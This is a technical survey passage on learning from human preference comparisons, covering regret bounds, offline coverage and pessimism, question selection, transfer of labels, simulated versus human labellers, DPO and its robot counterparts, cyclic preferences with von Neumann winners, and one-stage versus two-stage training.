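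In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) study an agent that runs two policies once each in every round and receives one comparison of the two trajectories. The regret for a round is the best policy's score minus the average score of the two policies. They assume finitely many states and actions, a trajectory score that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, known limits on the features and weights, and labellers who follow the logistic curve. The features may describe the trajectory as a whole, such as whether the robot brushed against a chair twice, so the best policy may have to remember earlier events.

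If the agent knows the transition probabilities, its total regret after $T$ rounds grows as $d\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithms and factors for the size of the problem. If it has to learn them, the regret is at most of order

$$\big(\sqrt{d} + H^2 + S\big)\sqrt{dT} + \sqrt{SATH},$$

again apart from logarithms. Since the total grows with $\sqrt{T}$, the average regret per round shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, and halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The number of possible trajectories, which grows exponentially with $H$, doesn't enter the formula. The slope of the link doesn't appear in it either, but the cost of a flat curve hasn't gone away. The algorithm for known transitions keeps a region of plausible weights, and the radius of that region is proportional to 1 divided by the smallest slope.

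Posterior sampling is a simpler way to decide which policies to compare. In each round, the algorithm of Novoseller and colleagues only has to solve two randomly drawn MDPs, as described earlier. They proved what they believed to be the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. The regret approaches a rate of

$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A},$$

where $T$ here counts single steps instead of rounds. The guarantee is an average over the problems that the algorithm's prior beliefs consider possible, and it holds only in the long run, not after a given number of comparisons.

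It also assumes a linear link, in which the preference probability rises in direct proportion to the gap. If the largest possible gap is 10, this link has a slope of 0.05 everywhere, so it has no flat part. But a labeller who followed it would behave oddly, picking the better of two trajectories only 75% of the time at a gap of 5, where the logistic curve gives 99%.

Novoseller and colleagues tested the method on three small simulated tasks, using a program to generate noisy comparisons from hidden rewards. The method was competitive with a similar algorithm that saw the numerical reward for every step. In one task, where a small reward near the start can distract the agent from a larger one further on, most versions learned best with slightly more than the minimum noise. Nearly perfect comparisons made it harder for the agent to move on from the small reward.

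Developers often already have some comparisons before the agent starts collecting its own. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) use such a dataset to form the initial beliefs for posterior sampling. They consider posterior sampling more practical than the *Dueling RL* algorithm because that algorithm is computationally infeasible. Their model describes the person who made the earlier comparisons with two numbers, one for how consistently that person chooses the option they think is better and one for how accurately they know the true reward.

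They ignore losses during learning and bound the shortfall of the final policy. Suppose that the old dataset alone yields a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, except with probability $\delta_2$. After $K$ further comparisons, the shortfall is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{10\,\delta_2 S^2AH^3\ln(2KSA/\delta_1) + 3SAH^2\varepsilon^2}{2K\big(1+\ln(SAH/\delta_1)\big) - \ln(SAH/\delta_1)}}$$

with probability at least $1 - 3\delta_1$. When $\varepsilon$ is very small, an old dataset that makes $\delta_2$ ten times smaller is worth about as much as ten times as many new comparisons. Agnihotri and colleagues also report that agents do substantially better when they know how competent the original labeller was.

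### Fixed datasets and coverage

Sometimes the agent can't make new attempts at all, for example because the data come from past medical treatments. What it can learn then depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the recorded trajectories represent those that a good policy would produce. Ren and Xie measure the coverage of a policy $\pi$ with

$$C(\pi) = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)},$$

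where $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that $\pi$ reaches state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$ there, and $\mu$ is the policy that produced the data. A low value means good coverage. If the recorded robot went through the gap in 5% of its attempts and took the long way in the rest, $C$ is 20 for a policy that always uses the gap and 1.05 for one that always takes the long way.

Poor coverage can mislead an algorithm that simply optimises the best-fitting reward. Suppose labellers preferred route A to B in 700 of 1,000 comparisons and route C to B in 4 of 5. The best-fitting rewards, relative to B, are 0.85 for A and 1.39 for C, so the agent would choose C based on only five comparisons.

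This is likely to happen when there are many rarely tried options. If twenty routes are exactly as good as B and each has been compared with it five times, there is a 98% chance that at least one of them wins four or more, and an algorithm that searches for the highest reward will find that route.

A *pessimistic* algorithm judges each option by its lowest plausible value given the data. Subtracting two standard errors from each estimate lowers A to 0.71 and C to −0.85, so the agent chooses A. That choice might be wrong, because C could be better, but the agent won't choose a route just because of a few lucky results.

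Ren and Xie apply this principle to complete tasks. Their algorithm, OPAC, starts with a policy that chooses actions at random. It then looks for a reward and a value function that make the current policy look as bad as possible compared with the recorded behaviour, with penalties for contradicting the labels or the Bellman equation. OPAC shifts the policy towards actions that look good even under this unfavourable estimate, then repeats both steps. For each attempt at the task, the agent picks one of the resulting policies at random and follows it to the end.

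They first consider labels that give a trajectory's total reward, possibly with noise. If each step is worth between 0 and 1, and the candidate functions can represent the true reward and the values it leads to, about

$$\frac{H^4\,C(\pi^*)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

trajectories are enough to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy $\pi^*$. Only the coverage of $\pi^*$ matters. Without pessimism, the data would have to cover every policy that the algorithm might choose, since a single overrated one could mislead it.

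Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can improve on the factor $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ in general. Doubling the task length $H$ can therefore require 16 times as many trajectories. When the data include a reward for every step, the known lower limit is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so having only the total reward adds a factor of $H$. This extra factor comes from compressing $H$ rewards into one label. Exploration and uncertainty about the environment can't explain it, because their hard example has one state per step, two actions and no chance events.

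For comparisons, the usual logistic loss replaces the squared error in the reward fit, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same. The leading term depends on $H$, $C(\pi^*)$ and $\varepsilon$ in the same way, but is multiplied by the constants for the comparison model. So if the range of returns is moderate, comparisons can be nearly as useful as noisy totals for planning from a fixed dataset.

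All of this assumes that a trajectory's value is the sum of its step rewards. Suppose instead that an attempt is worth 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Ren and Xie show that the number of trajectories needed can then double with each added step, even when $C(\pi^*)$ is at most 2 and the task involves no chance events. By their formula, bringing the expected shortfall below one eighth takes at least about 262,000 trajectories for a 20-step task and 275 billion for a 40-step one. Almost every recorded attempt contains a failed step, so almost every label is 0. Comparisons wouldn't help, because a labeller with this standard would have no reason to prefer one failed attempt to another. A labeller who gives credit for partial success provides much more information.

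### Collecting data during learning

An agent that can make new attempts should be optimistic instead of pessimistic, because it can test whether a promising policy is as good as it looks. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues searches for the reward and value function that predict the highest return while still fitting the data, follows the resulting policy, and has the labeller compare its trajectories with those of a fixed reference policy. Its guarantee depends on *coverability*, $C_{\text{cov}}$, the best coverage that a single ideal dataset could provide for all policies at once. The agent needs about $C_{\text{cov}}H^3/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, multiplied by a measure of how complex the candidate functions are. The powers of $H$ can't be compared directly with Ren and Xie's, because Chen and colleagues scale the total return to at most 1.

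The algorithm chooses the reward and the value function together. Chen and colleagues show that an agent that instead fits the reward first and then explores optimistically with it can get stuck, because an error in the fitted reward can lead the agent to places where it learns nothing that would correct the error. In a constructed worst case, no finite number of attempts is enough, so the two-stage approach in its simplest form has no general guarantee.

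They also construct tasks of only two steps, with known transition probabilities and $d$ features, for which about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts are enough if the learner sees a reward for each step. If it sees only the total reward, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with $d$, and comparisons contain even less information than totals.

More comparisons can't correct every kind of error. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) analyse agents that can't observe the true state and must infer it with a learned model of the environment. A chatbot, for example, sees a user's words but not the user's goals. One part of their bound on the error of the fitted reward shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, but another part depends on the accuracy of the environment model, and more comparisons don't reduce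 it.

### Choosing informative questions

Akrour estimates that preference-based methods with deep networks need at least 500 comparisons, orders of magnitude more than older methods that designed each question. At the speed of Christiano and colleagues' labellers, 500 comparisons take only 25 to 42 minutes, but some comparisons take much longer. In Akrour's own project on crop management, a trajectory is a growing season of decisions about planting, watering and fertilising, and 500 comparisons are probably too many. Sharing the work among several people, as Christiano and colleagues did, is also unsuitable if the system should learn one person's preferences.

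In principle, the agent should ask the question whose answer it expects to improve its choice the most. Finding that question takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to consider how each possible answer would change its beliefs. For some models of the labeller, it can instead show the set of trajectories that would make the best shortlist. A good shortlist contains different options that could each turn out to be the favourite, so comparing them is informative.

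With deep networks, even the shortcut can require solving a reinforcement learning problem before each question. Most deep methods therefore choose from clips that the agent has already produced. Christiano and colleagues picked pairs for which their ensemble of reward models gave different predictions. Akrour considers this too exploratory, because the agent only has to know the reward well enough to maximise it, not well enough to score every kind of bad behaviour accurately.

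In 2024 work that Akrour describes, Hu and colleagues instead chose pairs at random from the agent's most recent attempts and used a single reward model. Their method did better than those they compared it with. However, recent attempts by the same policy tend to look alike, and Akrour asks whether people would find them hard to rank.

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses both predicted reward and uncertainty to choose the robot's actions and the pairs to be compared. The robot learns a model of its environment and plans by imagining trajectories, with a bonus for those whose reward, dynamics or long-term value is uncertain. The method also ranks all stored pairs of segments and requests comparisons for those whose predicted reward is high but uncertain. It was tested on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door and hammering a nail. The table shows success rates averaged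 over all of training, so a method that learns sooner scores higher.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| UBP2 | 76.1% |
| UBP2 without its rule for choosing questions | 69.3% |
| UBP2 without any bonus for uncertainty | 62.6% |
| Meta-Reward-Net, no model of the environment | 61.6% |
| RUNE, no model of the environment | 60.8% |

Planning with a learned model did little better than the two older methods unless the robot also sought out uncertainty. Choosing better questions accounted for about half of the improvement. On the harder tasks, the rule for choosing questions also did better than choosing pairs by disagreement or by how evenly the model expects the labeller's choices to split.

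Nabail and colleagues prove that the average regret per attempt shrinks towards zero under their assumptions, but they acknowledge that the proof should make the role of the comparisons more explicit. The proof bounds regret in terms of the number of attempts, so it doesn't show how many labels are needed.

### Reusing labels from other tasks

Reusing comparisons from earlier tasks can also reduce the labeller's work. People tend to prefer robot arms that approach an object directly, avoid unnecessary movement and hold things steadily, whatever the task. PrefO2O, by Wang and colleagues (not the team behind the preference-to-reward interface), is designed to learn these shared preferences from about 100 human comparisons on each of a few earlier tasks. It then trains the robot on a new task without further human labels.

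PrefO2O first trains a network that describes each trajectory in a form common to all the tasks, along with a reward model that uses these descriptions. It represents each comparison by the difference between the two descriptions. On the new task, it matches pairs of new trajectories with pairs from the old tasks that play a similar role, and gives the new pairs the old labels. A copied label counts for less if the matched old pairs have conflicting labels or if the new pair looks unlike anything in the old data. PrefO2O then uses the copied labels to update the reward model while the robot practises.

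Across eight simulated tasks, PrefO2O learned faster and reached higher success rates or returns than other transfer methods. One of those methods also had 100 human labels on the new task, but it originally relied on about 10,000 labels from ten tasks. When the old labels came from a different robot, PrefO2O's performance fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues' experiments with PrefO2O show that about 300 human labels from other tasks can compete with simulated labels on the new task. This is impressive, but it differs from their claim that PrefO2O matches or exceeds methods trained with real human feedback. The strongest preference-based method in the comparison got its labels from the task's hidden reward, not from people.

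PrefO2O also did better than RL-VLM-F, which uses a vision-language model as the labeller. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model judging how plausible a picture looks and missing important differences in behaviour. They also report that its labels became far less accurate when the old tasks involved a different robot. RL-VLM-F doesn't use the old tasks, so this drop is hard to explain and makes that part of the comparison difficult to trust.

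### Labels from people and from hidden rewards

Much of the evidence on how many comparisons are needed comes from programs that label trajectory pairs using the task's true reward. For the robot studies, the table separates these labels from human ones.

| Study | Comparisons | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, eight tasks | 700 per task | People |
| Nayak and colleagues, off-road driving | 350 | People |
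| Taranovic and colleagues, two robot-arm tasks | 50 per person | People |
| Wang and colleagues, PrefO2O | 100 per earlier task, none on the new task | People |
| Taranovic and colleagues, ten robot-arm tasks | 50 or 500 | Program with access to an expert policy |
| Nabail and colleagues, ten robot-arm tasks | Varied by task | Program with access to the true reward |

Simulated labels are a reasonable way to compare algorithms. They are free, other researchers can reproduce them exactly, and the experimenter knows the right answer. If a method fails with perfect labels, it is unlikely to work with human labels.

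Success with simulated labels is weaker evidence, especially for methods that choose their own questions. These methods often select pairs that the reward model can't separate. A program that adds up the true rewards can name the better of two segments even if they differ by a hundredth of a point, so every such question yields a useful answer. A person comparing the same segments may do no better than chance. The repeated comparisons of chatbot replies described earlier also suggest that people are less consistent on close pairs. A rule for choosing questions can therefore look efficient in simulation because it favors close pairs, which people judge least reliably.

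A program that adds up rewards also judges segments exactly as most reward models assume. People may judge by regret or change their standards, and experiments with simulated labels can't measure how much harm this does. They also can't show how long a comparison takes, whether people get tired, or whether the task's official reward describes what they want. The accuracy figures for PrefO2O's copied labels have the same limitation, because they measure agreement with the hidden reward and not with the people whose preferences PrefO2O is meant to transfer.

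Few studies directly compare human labels with simulated ones. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, human labels were roughly as effective as 40% fewer simulated labels. At that rate, matching 500 simulated labels would take about 830 human labels. On their four-legged robot, however, human labels did better than simulated ones.

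## Can a policy be learned from comparisons without a reward model?

An agent can learn a policy from comparisons without a separate reward model. Some methods rank the actions available in each state, and others adjust the policy's probabilities to fit the labellers' choices. A third group looks for a policy that no other policy beats, which makes sense even when no reward fits the comparisons. All three skip a stage of training, but the most popular method still learns a reward, expressed through the policy's probabilities.

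### Ranking actions by simulation

*Preference-based policy iteration*, the 2012 method of Fürnkranz and colleagues, improves a policy in rounds:

1. The algorithm picks a set of sample states.
2. In each state, a simulator tries out pairs of actions. After the chosen action, the simulated agent follows its current policy.
3. The algorithm compares the resulting trajectories and records which action did better, provided the difference is statistically significant.
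4. A ranking model learns from these records to order the actions in any state.
5. The new policy takes the top-ranked action in each state, and the next round begins.

The ranking model has one small classifier for each pair of actions. Each classifier votes for one action in its pair, and the action with the most votes ranks first.

An older method ran the same simulations but learned from a state only if one action was significantly better than all the others. It discarded the state if the best two actions were about equal, even if both were clearly better than the rest. Fürnkranz and colleagues compared the two methods on balancing a pole on a cart and on driving a car out of a steep valley. The table shows the share of sample states that each method could learn from.

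| Available actions | Pole, clear winner required | Pole, any clear pair | Car, clear winner required | Car, any clear pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59% | 74% | 32% | 45% |
| 5 | 40% | 76% | 23% | 51% |
| 9 | 27% | 78% | 15% | 54% |

As the number of actions grew, the older method found a good policy less often, while the preference-based method's success rate hardly changed. Both methods used numerical rewards to compare trajectories in these tests, so the results show the benefit of using every clear comparison but do not show a benefit from doing without rewards.

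The second case study used no numerical rewards. It used the 2009 cancer-treatment simulation by Zhao and colleagues. Their reward design needed eight utility scores and four thresholds. Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced the scores and thresholds with a rule that survival is better than death, and that between two survivors, one treatment is better if neither the final tumour size nor the peak toxicity is worse. If each treatment is better on one measure, the rule doesn't rank them. The algorithm learned from 1,000 simulated patients, choosing one of four doses each month for six months.

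On 200 new patients, no random mixture of the four fixed doses could match the learned policy on both tumour size and toxicity. The learned policy also ranked ahead of each fixed dose and random dosing for survival.

In that study, the algorithm preferred whichever action won significantly more of ten simulated comparisons. Counting wins removes the need for numerical rewards but, like the Borda rule, ignores how much each win matters. With enough simulations, the robot at the kitchen door would learn to take the gap. Ignoring how much each win matters may have been less of a problem in the cancer simulation, because the risk of death rose with the same two measures that the rule compared.

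The method also requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state, which rules out most physical robots. Fürnkranz and colleagues hoped to remove this requirement with a preference-based version of Q-learning, but said they still lacked an equivalent of the Bellman equation for passing preferences from one state to another.

### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on comparisons in a single stage. It starts from the solution to the KL-penalised problem in the two-stage approach, where the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results by $Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

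$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

Every policy is therefore the best one for some reward, and this formula recovers that reward from the policy's probabilities. $Z(x)$ is too expensive to compute because it sums over all possible answers. But it is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. If $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other, the usual loss becomes

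$$L = -\ln \sigma\Big(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big).$$

*STAIF* (2026), which applies DPO to complex instructions, gives the same loss and calls the quantity in the first formula an *implicit reward*.

Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B a probability of 2% each, $\beta$ is 0.5, and labellers prefer A two thirds of the time. In the two-stage approach, the fitted reward gap is ln 2 = 0.69, and the best policy multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{0.69/0.5} = 4$. DPO reaches the same odds in one stage. If it raises A to 4% and lowers B to 1%, the implicit rewards are 0.35 and −0.35, the predicted preference for A is two thirds, and the loss is at its minimum.

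DPO still learns a reward implicitly. It uses the same link function as the Bradley-Terry model and, like that model, infers the size of reward differences from how inconsistent labellers are. If the labels for a pair are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the probability of the rejected answer approaches zero. After training, a developer can use the implicit reward to score new answers.

DPO removes the need to train a separate reward model and to sample answers during training. Avoiding sampling matters most when it is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) trained a research agent with DPO on about 21,000 pairs of trajectories so that the agent did not have to carry out new research tasks during training.

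A drawback of training on a fixed set of pairs is that it can shift probability to answers nobody compared. In the example, A could fall from 2% to 1% and B from 2% to 0.25%, and the loss would be the same as before, because it depends only on the ratio between the two changes. The remaining probability would go to other answers, and the loss for this pair doesn't depend on whether they are any good.

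### A counterpart for robots

DPO's derivation assumes that the policy determines the whole answer. A robot's policy determines whether it enters the gap, but luck also affects whether the cup spills. *Contrastive preference learning*, which Hejna and colleagues published in 2024, handles this by assuming that labellers judge by regret, so luck doesn't affect their choices.

Suppose the agent's objective includes a bonus, with weight $\alpha$, for keeping its actions varied. The best policy then takes each action with probability $e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $A^*$ is the optimal advantage under this objective. Turning this around gives $A^*(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi^*(a \mid s)$. Putting it into the regret model gives

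$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_t \ln \pi(a^1_t\mid s^1_t) - \alpha\sum_t \ln \pi(a^2_t\mid s^2_t)\Big).$$

Training raises the probability of the actions in the preferred segment relative to those in the other segment. The formula contains no transition probabilities, so the algorithm doesn't need a simulator or new attempts at the task.

With $\alpha = 1$, the best policy at the kitchen door takes the long way 88% of the time and the gap 12%. The logarithms of these probabilities, −0.13 and −2.13, differ by 2, which is also the difference in value between the two routes. A labeller who judges by regret prefers any trip by the long way to any trip through the gap 88% of the time, whether or not the cup spilled, and training on those labels recovers the policy.

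If the labeller judges outcomes instead, the same training fails. Under the Bradley-Terry model with the original returns, the labeller prefers a trip through the gap to one along the long way in about 70% of comparisons, because four in five trips through the gap end in a quick delivery. The trained policy would take the gap 70% of the time, although the gap has a lower average return. Fitting a separate advantage function under the regret model would lead to the same mistake, so the mistake comes from the assumption about labellers.

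### Learning a new task from a few comparisons

Both methods learn one policy for the task or tasks in the training data. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on many tasks. The transformer then adapts to a new task from a few comparisons in its input, without any change to its parameters.

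When the comparisons are between single actions, Dong and colleagues use the same substitution as DPO. Their reference policy gives all actions equal probability, so the reference terms cancel. They also give the rejected action less weight than the preferred one, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by spreading probability over many poor actions. With unequal weights, the loss no longer corresponds exactly to a Bradley-Terry reward.

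Dong and colleagues learn a reward from comparisons between whole trajectories. They consider optimising a policy directly from these comparisons less straightforward because each label applies to a whole trajectory. Their network takes the comparisons for a task as input and assigns a reward to each step. They then pass these rewards to an existing method for adapting to new tasks.

The test tasks were finding a hidden goal in a dark room and moving a robot hand to an unknown position. In the dark room, the direct method did about as well as a version trained on optimal actions. A method that also used rewards usually did better, but on the robot task the direct method outperformed both of these methods. Trajectory comparisons gave weaker results, although the agents still did better than one trained on the new task for 1,000 episodes.

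Programs generated all the labels, and the labels for single actions reflected how good each action would be in the long run. A person would need to know how to solve the task to give such labels, so the strongest results are the hardest to reproduce with human labellers.

### When preferences form a cycle

All methods that use the Bradley-Terry model assume that some reward explains the labels. Suppose labellers prefer reply A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. A reward would have to rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. If each pair is equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three replies the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair.

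Cycles can arise even if every labeller has a consistent ranking. Suppose there are three equally common groups, who rank the replies ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If everyone also picks the reply they rank lower 20% of the time, each majority is 60%. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that differences between raters often cause cycles. Individuals can also have cyclic preferences, as the psychologist Amos Tversky found in experiments in 1969.

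A policy that always gives A loses to one that always gives C, and the other two fixed choices fail in the same way. But a policy that picks each reply a third of the time ties with all of them. Against A, for example, it wins

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.4) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.6) = 0.5$$

of comparisons. No other mixture does this. If a policy gives the replies with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, its win rates against A, B and C are $0.5 + 0.1(c-b)$, $0.5 + 0.1(a-c)$ and $0.5 + 0.1(b-a)$. These always average 0.5, so unless all three probabilities are equal, at least one win rate is below a half.

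The equal mixture is the *von Neumann winner*, a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. Wang and colleagues, who also proposed the preference-to-reward interface, adopt the von Neumann winner as the goal when no reward fits the preferences. One always exists, although it may have to choose at random.

The von Neumann winner also avoids a weakness of the standard fit. In Shirali and colleagues' example with two types of people, the reply with the highest fitted reward changed when reply 3 became more common in the dataset. The von Neumann winner stays the same because it depends only on the preference probabilities. In this example, it is reply 2, which narrowly beats both of the others and has the highest average reward.

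But a policy can win most comparisons and still be worse on average. In the example from *The Sign Estimator*, a reply that 30% of people strongly dislike still wins 51% of comparisons, so it is the von Neumann winner. Wang and colleagues note that if a reward explains the labels and the environment is deterministic, the von Neumann winner is an optimal policy. It may not be optimal when outcomes are random. The robot that takes the gap wins 70% of comparisons against the one that goes the long way, so the von Neumann winner takes the gap and spills the cup one time in five.

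### Finding the winner through self-play

The definition of a von Neumann winner describes a game between two players. Each player controls an agent in a separate copy of the task. When both agents finish, a labeller compares the two trajectories, and the player whose trajectory is preferred gets a point. A pair of policies is in *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Wang and colleagues show that each policy in such a pair is a von Neumann winner, as long as neither player can react to what happens in the other's copy.

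When labellers judge only the final states, two ordinary learning algorithms can find the equilibrium by playing each other. In each round, the winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser a reward of 0. Each algorithm's rewards keep changing because its opponent is also learning, so both must be able to handle rewards chosen by an opponent.

If each algorithm's total regret after $K$ rounds is at most $b\sqrt{K}$, then $(4b/\varepsilon)^2$ rounds are enough to find a policy that no other policy beats more than $50\% + \varepsilon/2$ of the time. Learning from judgements of whole trajectories requires a more complex algorithm and further assumptions.

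In the cycle, a player who always switched to whatever beats the current policy would move from A to C, then to B, then back to A, and never settle. The average over a full loop is the equal mixture, which is why guarantees for games of this kind often apply to the average of the policies played and not the latest one.

For language models, the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a "general preference" approach. It replaces the reward model with a network that takes two replies and predicts which one people would prefer. The network can represent cyclic preferences because it makes a separate prediction for each pair. Training then looks for the Nash equilibrium of a game that also rewards varied replies.

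Some methods called "self-play" have a different aim. SPIN, from 2024, trains a model to prefer human-written answers to its own. Swamy and colleagues prove that a variant of SPIN, which replaces the logistic loss with a linear one, has the same expected update as ordinary training on the human answers. The term for the model's own answers averages to zero because the model's probabilities always sum to 1. The proof doesn't cover the original logistic version, but it shows that generating answers for comparison doesn't by itself add information.

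The more cyclic people's preferences are, the more a general preference model can improve on a reward. In Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena, giving each chatbot a single score lost almost no information, so a general model has little room to improve on comparisons between chatbots. Preferences among individual replies could be more cyclic.

### One stage or two on the same data

Swamy and colleagues prove that the one-stage and two-stage approaches produce the same policy from any number of comparisons if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, the optimisation is exact, and the network can represent the best policies. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, so the extra stage has no advantage under these conditions.

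In practice, training in two stages often works better than training in one. Swamy and colleagues tested this on summarising online posts, keeping everything else as similar as possible. The one-stage version trained a small language model with DPO on human comparisons. The two-stage version first fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same network. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the language model on those pairs.

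The two-stage version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, as judged by the language model GPT-4o, and the gap stayed about the same with less data. Both versions used the same loss and the same number of training steps, so neither the choice of algorithm nor longer training can explain the difference. A second stage also improved a model already trained with DPO, without new human labels.

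Robot experiments suggest the same conclusion. When Taranovic and colleagues tested simulated walking and running, two methods that fit a separate model to the comparisons had higher average returns than contrastive preference learning on every task. The table shows results with 500 comparisons.

| Task | Contrastive preference learning | P-IQL | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 563 | 847 | 784 |
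| HalfCheetah | 950 | 1,031 | 968 |
| Hopper | 398 | 571 | 552 |
| Walker2d | 446 | 947 | 726 |

The HalfCheetah differences are within the margin of error, but the others are substantial. Contrastive preference learning also trailed on the robot-arm tasks, where the simulated labeller closely matched the regret model, so a mismatch with the labeller is unlikely to be the cause there. With 50 human comparisons, contrastive preference learning opened a door 56% of the time and P-IQL 64%. Imitating all the data and ignoring the comparisons succeeded 74% of the time, so 50 labels may be too few to separate the two approaches.

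### Why a separate reward model can help

One explanation is that fresh samples limit how far the policy drifts. A fixed dataset may not include the answers that the policy drifts towards, as in the example where A and B both became less likely. Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that direct methods need broader data coverage than methods that sample from the current policy. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because both versions in their experiment used the same penalty for drifting. Their argument isn't decisive, because DPO's penalty acts only through its training pairs, which differed between the two versions.

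They also tested whether more samples would help the optimisation, but nearly tripling the number of posts that the model summarised hardly changed the result. A second stage still improved the DPO-trained model when all the comparisons were between summaries from a single model, so the advantage did not depend on a varied dataset.

Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. In a maze, a reward model can learn from a few examples that reaching the exit without crossing a wall is good, while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction. Reinforcement learning can then work out the turns from the simple reward, so the two-stage approach only has to search policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

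This applies to text because a policy has to score each token by everything that might follow it, while a reward model scores the finished answer. Consistent with this, reward models that scored whole summaries did better on held-out comparisons than ones built from token probabilities, and DPO's implicit reward did worst. Reward models much smaller than the policy were also nearly as good as policy-sized ones at picking the best of several summaries.

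The explanation also implies that the advantage should disappear when writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues tried two such cases. For two-word summaries, a second stage raised the win rate by only about one point. When the score measured word overlap with one human summary, the second stage brought no improvement, since a model able to judge by that score could also produce the summary it rewards.

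These are good tests, but their results could have other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than longer ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them. In the other test, the reward model was not given the human summary it was supposed to match, so its scores may have been unreliable.

### When direct training does better

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that neither approach is always better. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, which one does better depends on what the two networks can represent.

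| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network can express the best policy | Equal | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy network can't | Two stages are at least as good | Either can win |

If only the reward model is too limited, the two-stage approach passes its errors on to the policy, while DPO avoids them by learning from the labels directly. If only the policy is too limited, the two-stage approach finds the available policy with the highest value, while DPO finds the one that best predicts the labels. These may be different policies, and collecting fresh comparisons for DPO doesn't fix this.

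When both networks are limited in exactly the same way, the two approaches tie, but DPO with fresh comparisons can beat both. People label these new comparisons, whereas in the experiment by Swamy and colleagues, the old reward model labelled the fresh pairs.

Shi and colleagues also study limited data, using a task with two-token answers and $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward for the first token. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error of a separate reward model can shrink roughly as $k \ln d / n$, while DPO's error shrinks no faster than $d/n$. With 1,000 features and 10 that matter, the first rate is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. DPO can't exploit the fact that the reward depends on few features, because the probability of the first token also depends on how the reference model tends to continue.

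The theorem behind this ratio doesn't establish an advantage for reward models that developers could train in practice. The fast rate requires searching for the features that matter, which is impractical when there are many features. A practical method has a guaranteed error of about $\sqrt{k \ln d/n}$. But the lower limit on DPO's error applies only once $n$ is around $d^2$ or more, and in that range the practical method's guarantee is weaker than DPO's own.

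The experiments are small but support the general pattern. Shi and colleagues trained a language model with 774 million parameters and used another model to supply the true reward. The two-stage approach did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO with fresh comparisons did better when they restricted the reward model instead. In tests with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

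This helps reconcile earlier results. The 2023 paper that introduced DPO reported that DPO could beat the two-stage approach, but according to Shi and colleagues, that comparison used a relatively weak reward model. In later studies with better reward models, the two-stage approach performed better.

Some methods combine the approaches. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes one that trains a separate preference model on the comparisons, then uses squared error to train the policy so that its implicit reward gaps match the preference model's outputs. This gives each pair a finite target, so a unanimous label no longer pushes the rejected answer's probability ever closer to zero.

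Whether training uses one stage or two may also matter less than the quality of the preference data. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes mixed results from comparisons of DPO with two-stage training using PPO. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), one of the studies it covers, switching from DPO to PPO improved results by up to 2.5%, while better preference data improved them by up to 8%.
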